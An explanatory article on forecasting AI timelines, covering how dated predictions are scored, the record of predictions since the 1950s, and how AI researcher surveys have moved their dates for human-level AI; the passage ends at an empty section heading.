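# Forecasting AI timelines: the record of dated predictions and the weight of wars, pandemics and disasters

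## What a dated AI forecast says and how it is scored

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will gain particular abilities, and when those abilities will change work, science or daily life. People have put dates on such events since the 1950s. The dates come from public statements by scientists and company heads, surveys of researchers, tournaments that score each forecaster's accuracy, and models that extrapolate measured trends. Most of the attention goes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly defined as AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do.

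Current estimates of when AGI will arrive differ widely. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median of 2042 for a similar milestone, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), an article in the Hungarian business press. Governments, companies and students choosing a profession plan around dates like these, so it matters how accurate earlier forecasts have been. It also matters what the forecasters left out, because a war, a pandemic or an earthquake could interrupt AI development in the many years before a date like 2042.

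### The four parts of a forecast

A complete forecast has a milestone (the event), a date, a probability, and the assumptions behind them. Lifland and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, a research group, gave all four. They put the probability of "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" by the end of 2027 at 35–65%, assuming that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development. The range is wide, but specific enough for readers to hold the forecasters to it.

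Public statements usually lack at least two of these parts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions, had settled five by September 2026, with one hit and four misses. The hit was an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses were that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. In the site's short wording, only the last two include a year, and none of the five includes a probability or an assumption. Some of the events are also vague, since the wording doesn't specify whose code AI would write, or how many agents would join the workforce and what they would do. The site lists no author and chooses its own cases, so one hit in five does not estimate how often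 such predictions succeed.

A percentage in a forecast can describe the milestone rather than the probability of reaching it. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) gives Alan Turing's 1950 estimate as a 30% pass rate on the Turing test by the year 2000. In that test, a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. The 30% is how often the machine should fool its judges. Turing gave no probability that a machine would reach that rate.

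Armstrong and his co-authors recommend rewriting loose statements until events could prove them wrong. One of their examples is a prediction of an AI "Omega point" in 2040, where a reader first has to work out what would count as an Omega point. They also recommend stating hidden assumptions. This usually makes a forecast weaker but more likely to be true, because it then covers only futures in which those assumptions hold.

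### Milestones and the meanings of AGI

Forecasting platforms deal with vague milestones by publishing the test in advance. The later ruling on whether the event happened, under those published criteria, is the question's resolution. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a question on a website that collects forecasts from the public, shows how much detail this takes. One unified system has to do all of the following:

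- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, sentences whose pronouns make sense only to a reader who knows something about the world;
- match the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
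- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

Everyone knows beforehand that if people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts the author chooses will decide by majority vote.

Metaculus also runs a stricter question, whose wording appears in a copy on another forecasting site, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Among other things, the system has to get through a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it and can send images and audio as well as text. Around the middle of 2026, the Metaculus median was 3 September 2027 for the easier milestone and 8 November 2030 for the stricter one, so the choice of definition moved the forecast date of AGI by more than three years.

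In surveys, a smaller change of wording moves the forecast date much further. AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016, uses two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" is AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" is reached when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the US research organisation RAND, gives the 2023 survey's median dates as 2047 for the first milestone and 2116 for the second, although one would expect similar dates because occupations consist of tasks. Portfolio reports medians of 2042 and 2098 from the December 2024 round.

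The survey paper does not explain why the gap is so large, though it suggests that the different definitions and wordings may contribute. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's definition concerns only what people could build. It seems more likely that respondents react to the wording, in which case neither year precisely reflects what they believe.

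The RAND review distinguishes three stages of an AI capability. It first exists in a laboratory, then businesses and the public use it widely, and then it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. Forecasts that seem to conflict may refer to different stages, so a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right.

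Even when researchers share a definition of AGI, they can still disagree about whether it already exists, and therefore about who forecast it well. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers, defining AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the results, 22.3% said that such AI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% thought it impossible.

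### The median year and the most likely year

"AGI in 2030" can refer to the median, the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival, or to the mode, the single most likely year. The two coincide when the forecaster's uncertainty is symmetrical. With AI it rarely is, because the milestone cannot arrive before today but could take decades. The invented forecast below, made as if at the start of 2027, has this lopsided shape.

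| Year | Chance of arrival in that period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 20% | 25% |
| 2029 | 15% | 40% |
| 2030 | 12% | 52% |
| 2031 | 10% | 62% |
| 2032 | 8% | 70% |
| 2033–2040 | 20%, spread evenly | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | – |

The mode is 2028 and the median falls late in 2030. Suppose this forecaster writes a story in which the milestone arrives in 2028. The story uses the most likely year, and its author still thinks there is an 80% chance that the year is wrong and a 75% chance that the milestone comes later. (The forecast has no average date, since "never" has no year to average.)

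Several newspapers confused the mode with the median when they covered AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by a co-author, explained at the launch that 2027 was still the modal year but that the lead author's median had already moved to 2028. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the newspapers later compared the old mode with a new median and reported the whole difference as a delay. The lead author's median had moved later, from 2028 to December 2030, but by less than that comparison implied.

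Reporting two points of the distribution avoids much of the trouble. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* suggests replacing a survey's median with a statement such as "20% by 2048, 80% by 2103". Metaculus shows the range that holds the middle half of the crowd's probability. For the stricter AGI question, that range was March 2028 to October 2036, beginning less than three years before the median and ending almost six years after it.

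### Calibration and the Brier score

Once a question resolves, a forecast probability can be scored. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If an AI passes a test before the deadline, a forecaster who gave that a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and one who gave it 10% scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

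Squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe. A forecaster who believes the probability is *q* and states *p* expects a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term doesn't depend on *p*, so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 by stating 70% and 0.30 by stating 100%.

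Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast informative. If 50 of 100 questions turn out yes, a forecaster who said 50% on every question is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which events were more likely, and their Brier score is 0.25. A second forecaster says 90% on fifty of the questions, 45 of which turn out yes, and 10% on the other fifty, 5 of which turn out yes. This forecaster is just as well calibrated and has a better average score of 0.09.

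Real scores can come close to that. *AI forecasting in 2026*, an overview of research comparing AI forecasters with people, lists a score of 0.095 for the human crowd on 177 Metaculus questions. It lists 0.111 for the median forecast of superforecasters (people selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments) on a different set. These numbers don't show that the crowd was better, because easier questions lower everyone's score.

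A forecast of a date can be scored the same way once it is turned into yes-or-no statements. The invented forecast in the table implies a 25% chance that the milestone arrives by the end of 2028 and a 52% chance that it arrives by the end of 2030. If it arrives in 2029, those two statements score 0.06 and 0.23.

A real example is Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024), about a set of abstract reasoning puzzles by the researcher François Chollet. The question opened in July 2024 and resolved on 20 December 2024. The median forecast was July 2026, with the middle half between June 2025 and March 2028. The median was about a year and a half too late, and the forecasters had given less than a 25% chance to a date that early. Only four people took part, so this is not a test of the platform.

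Even with a larger crowd, a single miss like that would be weak evidence of poor calibration. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 90% on ten separate questions has a 65% chance of getting at least one wrong. Five or more wrong would be much stronger evidence, because a calibrated forecaster would do that badly only about once in 600 such sets.

This arithmetic needs stated probabilities, and AI Forecast Ledger doesn't give them for its five forecasts, four of which missed. If every speaker had meant 90% and the events were independent, the chance of at least four misses would be about 1 in 2,000. If every speaker had meant 30%, it would be more than half. For AGI, Sarma and colleagues note that the field lacks resolved forecasts on which to check anyone's calibration, so the evidence has to come from smaller and nearer milestones.

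### Misjudged technology and outside shocks

A forecaster can get a date wrong by misjudging the technology, as the forecasters on the puzzle question did. The problem may be harder or easier than it looked, or a method may stop improving. The date can also be wrong because of an exogenous shock, a disruption that starts outside AI development, such as a war, a pandemic or an earthquake.

Suppose a forecast extends a trend to predict a certain test score by 2030, and the score is not reached. The forecast gets the same Brier score whether researchers ran out of ideas in 2028 or a war shut the main chip factories that year. In the first case, the trend was a poor guide, and forecasters need a better model of AI progress or wider ranges. In the second, the trend may have been a good guide to a world without the war, and forecasters need a base rate, meaning how often wars or pandemics of that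 size have happened in the past. A long-range forecast has to account for both misjudgement and shocks, so the records of past AI predictions and past disasters are both relevant.

Most forecasts don't state what they assume about wars, pandemics and disasters. Armstrong and colleagues found it hard to imagine a history in which technological civilisation endured but Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, broke down. Sarma and colleagues are more open than most about their assumptions. Their analysis largely assumes that current investment and improvement will continue. They list a technical plateau, shortages of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation as things that could end this, but not war, pandemic or natural disaster.

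Lifland and colleagues make their forecast conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown, which leaves a similar gap. The forecast would be void if governments agreed to pause AI development, but it would count as a miss if an earthquake stopped chip production, because that slowdown would not be deliberate.

Shocks also make it harder to judge forecasts by counting misses, because counting works only when the questions are independent. Suppose ten forecasters each give a 90% chance to each of ten advances happening by 2030, and a war in 2028 delays them all past 2030. The hundred misses share one cause, so they provide little more evidence about anyone's understanding of AI than a single miss would.

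## Public predictions with dates since the 1950s

The best-known failures in AI forecasting happened because forecasters misjudged how hard the problems were, not because of wars or disasters. Most of these forecasters expected results too soon. Others expected them too late, and their mistakes are easier to overlook because few people collect them.

### Chess in ten years and all work in twenty

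In November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, put a date on four achievements in a banquet address to American operations researchers. He had written it with Allen Newell, and it appeared in print as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Conversable Economist (2020), an economics blog, reprints the list. Within ten years:

- a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it;
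- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about them.

Only the chess prediction has a clear outcome. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, 40 years after the prediction instead of ten. The other three lack a test, because Simon didn't say which theorems would count as important or which critics would have to approve.

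Simon had little evidence for his dates, which he based on existing programs and the speed of research at the time. He warned his audience that successful programs were still very few. One played a fair game of checkers, several played rudimentary chess, and a computer at the University of Illinois composed music. His chess prediction required programs to advance from that rudimentary level to the world title in a decade.

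Simon still defended the predictions 41 years later. In a 1998 email exchange with Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and added that he would make them again. That is fair if the point was to name the right event, but anyone who had planned around the date would have waited an extra 30 years.

Simon also famously predicted that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do. RealClearBooks' *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) dates the prediction to 1965. Muehlhauser (2016), who read many early forecasts in their original context for the funder Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face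 to face, so Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI.

The context softens Simon's economic forecast, since he expected people to go on working. It softens his technical forecast less, because comparative advantage depends on what people do relatively best, and they can keep it even when machines are able to do every job. His claim about what machines would be able to do was still wrong.

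The mathematician I. J. Good was more careful, but also too early. Muehlhauser quotes his 1959 guess that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half (about 1972 to 1989), if it came within a century at all. In 1962 Good named 1978 as the year machines would take over the hardest problems of science. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, around 1994, give or take ten years. His date had moved about 16 years later in eight years, and even 2004, the end of the last range, was too early.

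### The remark attributed to Minsky

The most extreme prediction of the period is attributed to Marvin Minsky of MIT, though he may not have made it. Darrach (1970) quotes him in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a Life magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, or by 1978 at the latest. Darrach reports that other researchers found this somewhat wishful and that many said they would need 15 years.

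Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser collects considerable evidence on his side. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal soon after the article appeared, and in a later interview he called the quotation made up. Bert Raphael, one of the robot's builders, said that Darrach had described things he never saw, and that many quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also contains plain errors. It calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and it describes the robot as able, with the right equipment, to explore the moon for months on its own, when according to the historian Daniel Crevier it could barely get down a straight corridor.

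Minsky's own view in 1970 is less certain. He later said he had shared his colleague John McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to 400 years. The earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that view is from 1981, and in 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy of the rebuttal.

The quotation is too doubtful to use as evidence about expert forecasts. Minsky's own writing was also too optimistic, though less so. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. If a generation is 30 years, that deadline passed in 1997.

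### Dreyfus and other doubters

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked this optimism in a 1965 report for RAND that compared AI research to alchemy. Armstrong and colleagues credit him with predicting that the enthusiasm would fade and that decent chess computers were a long way off. He based his argument on a pattern he saw throughout the field, in which early success led to lofty claims and then to unexpected difficulties.

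Armstrong and colleagues judge that Dreyfus turned out to be right, although his opponents' estimate would have seemed more reliable at the time. His opponents had more of the usual signs of expertise. They included the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, and some of them had designed working computers. The organisers had proposed that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language.

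Dreyfus also made mistakes. RealClearBooks quotes his claim that no chess program could play even amateur chess. That was true in 1965, but by 1970 the program Mac Hack could outplay some gifted amateurs, if Darrach is right. Dreyfus also often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when, as Muehlhauser points out, he meant a computer programmed with the symbolic methods of his day. Taken literally, such statements ruled out far more than his arguments supported. Muehlhauser still considers Dreyfus's critique of those methods largely correct.

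Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and helped organise the Dartmouth workshop, has a better record than the optimists. In 1963 he expected remarkable advances within ten or twenty years from heuristic programming, the approach of Simon and Newell. He expected little spectacular progress from simulated networks of nerve cells in the next decade or two, and he was right, since neural networks became the leading method only much later. He also thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, but gave no date.

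Shannon also warned that predictions are more often too conservative, because people tend to extend the past along a straight line while technology tends to grow exponentially.

A prediction without a date is hard to refute. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said he would bet that an IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, asked how long they would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

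### The study of 95 predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, because a handful of famous forecasters can't show how people usually forecast AI. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with advanced AI, had collected the predictions from the literature. Ninety-five of them gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

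Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, or the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% probability. If a source reported several experts' predictions, he used the median expert's. If someone had dated only a weaker or a stronger form of AI, he used that date without adjusting it.

Reducing each prediction to a single year makes the predictions comparable but hides how sure each person was. Good's "1994, give or take ten years" becomes 1994. Some cases also required judgement. "Within thirty years", said in 1970, becomes 1985, the midpoint, if it describes a range and 2000 if it describes a deadline.

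The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. Predictions most often placed AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 21 of the 62 labelled expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 labelled non-expert (39%). One proposed explanation is that such a date is close enough to make a researcher's work seem relevant, but too distant to be proved wrong during that researcher's career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

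Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, and their horizons looked much like those of the rest. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that newer predictions may share the old errors. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because human-level AI had not arrived by 2012 and so any prediction whose date had passed had to be a failure. The failed group also leans towards shorter horizons, since a prediction made in 1970 for 2050 could not yet have failed.

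The study's most widely repeated conclusion was that experts predict no better than non-experts. The evidence was that the two groups gave similar dates. The study could not measure accuracy because no predictions had come true.

### The classification error

Even that evidence rested on an error, as Armstrong and Sotala agreed. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, a post for AI Impacts, Grace (2016) pointed out that the public database has no column separating experts from non-experts. It does have a column for how each person arrived at their prediction, and 62 predictions are marked "expert authority" there, exactly the supposed number of experts.

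The label seems to cover experts who gave only their intuition as a reason, and non-experts who relied on experts. An expert who argued from a model therefore went into the non-expert group. Five people, including Good, appear in both groups. The error also undermines the 2014 paper by Armstrong and colleagues, which repeated the claim.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the kind of person who made them. Grace gives his results:

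| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups do differ, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". AGI researchers and futurists gave the earliest dates, and people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to choose it as a career. The correction overturns the claim about expertise, but the predictions still vary widely and, except among "others", still tend to fall one or two decades away. The table doesn't show that experts forecast better, because a difference in dates doesn't show which are more accurate.

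Another weakness is that the predictions aren't independent. Muehlhauser examined 65 of them and traced about 70% to three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and interviews by one blogger in 2011 and 2012. The collection contains only three predictions published between 1971 and 1992. Someone with other contacts might have found quite different forecasts.

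### Company leaders since 2024

Many of the best-known recent predictions come from the heads of AI companies, who gain if others believe them. Fortune (2025) reports that many researchers see these claims as marketing, and that the claims help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. This is a reason for suspicion, but several of the predicted dates have now passed, so those predictions can be checked against what happened.

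In 2024 Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series grading such predictions, rates this mostly false but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. In 2025 Musk said that digital superintelligence, meaning AI "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure", which means by the end of 2026. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues still placed a similar milestone in the future.

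Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that "we may see the first AI agents join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change what companies produce, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026). AI Forecast Ledger's shorter, less guarded version has AI agents joining the workforce that year, and it counts the prediction as a miss. Almost no outcome could prove the original wrong, because it says "may". Without that word, a few agents in paid use would satisfy the first half, but testing the second half would require a measure of output, which Altman didn't name.

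Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Admits Getting AI's Timeline Wrong* quotes Altman in August 2026 as saying of AI adoption that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". He had expected rapid disruption of software businesses after GPT-4 came out in 2023, and he blamed the economy's inertia for the delay. Slow adoption doesn't mean that forecasts of what the models can do were wrong.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, so by September 2025. Taylor marks this as false "in the relevant sense" and rejects the number of lines as a measure. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Amodei's prediction missed its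 deadline for code in general, but it came true for Anthropic's own code at most a year late.

Another figure from the filing supports Taylor's objection to counting lines. Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer who still wrote as much by hand as in 2024 would have written only about 2% of their 2026 code that way. AI can therefore write more than 90% of the code without people writing any less.

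Amodei's larger predictions are still open. Fortune quotes him as saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026", which gives only the earliest plausible date. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports his stronger prediction that AI systems will be broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. That prediction will be wrong if they aren't by the end of 2027.

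### Early by months, or too late

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who had published his own forecasts in 2025, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that company leaders were almost the only group that had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Someone who had read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. Amodei's prediction fits that rule if it refers to Anthropic's own code.

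Two predictions by other people in Taylor's collection were also only months too early. One forecaster gave a 60% chance that in 2025 a particular line of OpenAI models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Another forecaster expected a score of 75% by the end of 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test across many academic subjects. The best score at the time was 37.2%. In November 2026 a new model reached 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

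Most people outside the companies underestimated AI progress. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had also given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by December 2027. Part of his explanation, which resembles Shannon's warning from 1963, is that he hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% on an exponential trend is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

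Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, came much closer. In 2025 he said that world-class AI mathematicians were likely to emerge within a year. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Taylor's collection also includes a correct prediction by Marcus, that no single system would solve more than four of a fixed set of difficult tasks by the end of 2025.

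Todd's rule about company leaders needs caution, because he formulated it after the events and it fits a wide range of outcomes. A six-month prediction still fits if the event takes eighteen months. The rule also comes from a period of unusually fast progress and would have failed in the 1950s. Tripling Simon and Newell's ten-year forecast gives 1987, a decade before Deep Blue's victory.

### Why lists of failures give no failure rate

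Several websites collect AI predictions that went wrong. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* is a self-described curated list of famous predictions that proved far too optimistic. AGIRecord includes an explanation of why a prediction is "considered incorrect". Such lists are useful for finding quotations, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of predictions that came true. A list of 40 failures could come from 50 predictions, a failure rate of 80%, or from 400, a rate of 10%.

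A list that included the correct predictions could still mislead. Of the 12 predictions about 2025 that Taylor collected, one was correct, one was partially correct and ten were false or mostly false. Taylor notes that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely than others to expect impressive AI. Muehlhauser suspects a similar bias in the early record, because most publications gave no view on the pace of progress and doubters had less reason to write one down. Forecasts that were too slow also seldom look like failures. If someone predicts an event "by 2030" and it happens in 2026, the prediction counts as correct even if they expected it to take until 2029.

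A better record includes every prediction from a source that committed itself in advance. State of AI Report (2026), an annual review by investors, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of the 69 graded so far, from the 2018 to 2025 editions, 33 were hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The success rate is 48%, or 57% if each partial hit counts as half.

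These forecasters did better than random guessing, which would have scored well below half because most of the predictions concerned unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. They didn't attach probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration.

In the editions up to 2024, predictions about adoption, products and company behaviour were the most accurate, scoring 75% with partial hits counted as half. Research predictions scored 63%, hardware 44%, and investment and geopolitics 38% each, though there were only four predictions about investment and four about geopolitics. The misses were more often about timing than direction. For example, one 2023 prediction was that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within a year. This happened, but after the deadline.

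State of AI Report grades its own predictions, and self-grading can be unreliable. When Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers check the predictions that the futurist Ray Kurzweil made in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the results were surprisingly good, but Kurzweil's own assessment was very inaccurate. State of AI Report publishes a reason for every verdict, so readers can regrade the predictions. The partial hits leave the most room for disagreement. Counting all 13 as misses gives a hit rate of 48%, and counting them all as hits gives 67%. For the ten predictions made in 2025, five of them partial hits, the range is 20% to 70%.

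## Surveys that asked AI researchers for dates

Collections of public predictions overrepresent people who wanted to make one. A survey reduces that bias by asking everyone on a list the same question, including researchers who would never have volunteered a date. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked participants in a London lecture series when machines would reach roughly human-level intelligence. Most answered 50 years or more, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). That meant 2022 or later, so the majority was right and did better than the famous optimists of the time.

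The dates a survey produces depend heavily on who is asked. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a poll from 2012 and 2013 about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They approached the 100 most cited authors in AI, members of the Greek AI association, and people who had attended any of three conferences, two of them about AGI. The median respondent gave an even chance of such machines by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The AGI conference groups gave the earliest dates, so a poll with more of their members would have produced an earlier median. AGI researchers also gave the earliest dates in Armstrong's re-sorted predictions.

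### Who answers

AI Impacts chooses its respondents by publication record. In 2016 and 2022 it invited researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In 2023 it expanded the list to six venues and wrote to every author whose contact details it could find, about 20,000 people. To avoid attracting only people with strong opinions, the team described the topic in the 2023 invitation just as "the future of AI progress" and paid respondents about $50, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* by Katja Grace, who leads the surveys.

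Most researchers who are sent the surveys don't reply. *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander's essay on the first two surveys, gives response rates of 21% in 2016 and 17% in 2022. The rate fell to 15% in 2023 and 10% in December 2024, though AI Impacts points out that about 10% is normal for a mailing of this size.

A low response rate distorts a survey's result only if non-respondents hold different views from respondents. AI Impacts looked up many of the non-respondents in 2023 and found one difference relevant to the dates. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely as average to reply, and those who did reply expected human-level AI earlier than other respondents did. If everyone had replied, the survey would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

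Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably also underrepresented in the sample, because those companies publish less at these venues than they used to, as Portfolio reports from the 2024 survey. This too may make the median later. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers, found academics more sceptical of explosive AI progress than researchers at those companies.

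### From individual answers to one date

Each respondent gives only a few points on a probability curve. Some receive fixed probabilities, such as 10%, 50% and 90%, and name a year for each, while others receive fixed years and give a probability for each. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. The published median is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

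The published median is the date when the average of the researchers' probabilities reaches 50%, which can differ from the middle researcher's date. Suppose three researchers put the chance of arrival by 2040 at 60%, 55% and 5%. Two of the three think arrival by then is more likely than not, but the average is 40%, so the published median falls after 2040. The average also doesn't show how much researchers disagree, so a reanalysis of the 2023 answers for AI Impacts recommends showing the range that covers the middle half of the individual researchers' probability curves.

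In the 2016 survey, researchers' answers depended on whether the question fixed the years or the probabilities, even for near-term abilities, which wouldn't happen if they had settled views. In Alexander's example, an image classification task, researchers who had to name the year with a 50% chance said 2020, but those who had to give a probability for 2026 also said 50%.

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) notes that the dates for human-level AI are all conditional on "human scientific activity" continuing "without major negative disruption". The medians therefore leave out the possibility of a war or pandemic bad enough to set science back. A researcher who thinks such a disruption is possible should have a later date, with that risk included, than the one the survey records.

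### How far the date has moved

The table gives the medians for AI Impacts' two milestones, high-level machine intelligence ("all tasks") and full automation of labour ("all occupations"). The figures come from Portfolio, Alexander and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

| Survey | Researchers counted | All tasks | Years away | All occupations | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
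| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 56 years |

The all-tasks date hardly moved for six years, and stood at 2059 in the 2022 survey (some write-ups give 2060). *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a date of 2060 from a separate survey in late 2019, which asked about machines able to do all or almost all tasks that people can do. The all-tasks date then moved 12 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, and another five years earlier by December 2024.

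The release of ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is the obvious explanation for the jump. But AI Impacts also went from two venues to six in 2023, so some of the change could come from asking different people. The 2024 survey used the same six venues as the 2023 one, so a change of venues doesn't explain its further shift of five years.

The surveys show changes in the field's opinion more than changes in individuals' opinions, since only 45 of the roughly 740 people who answered in 2022 had also answered in 2016. Some of the 2016 respondents were surveyed again in 2019. Their combined median had moved from 2062 to 2076, in the opposite direction from the later surveys, but the group was so small that the shift could be chance.

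The expected wait for human-level AI in these surveys fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. That doesn't fit the sceptics' joke that it is always 30 years away, which Alexander calls Platt's Law, after the writer Charles Platt. All three revisions were towards earlier dates, which suggests that researchers have been slow to take in new evidence. A forecaster who had already allowed for foreseeable progress would have no reason to keep revising in the same direction. But there have been only three revisions, and the first moved the date by only two years.

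*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presented AI Impacts' 2024 results in September 2026, when the answers were 21 months old. The Cybernews survey of October 2026 is more recent, and by Playtech's figures, 66% of its 103 respondents said that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. That is far sooner than 2042, but Cybernews asked about a wide range of intellectual tasks, while AI Impacts asks about every task. Because the questions and samples are so different, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from researchers changing their minds.

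### All tasks and all occupations

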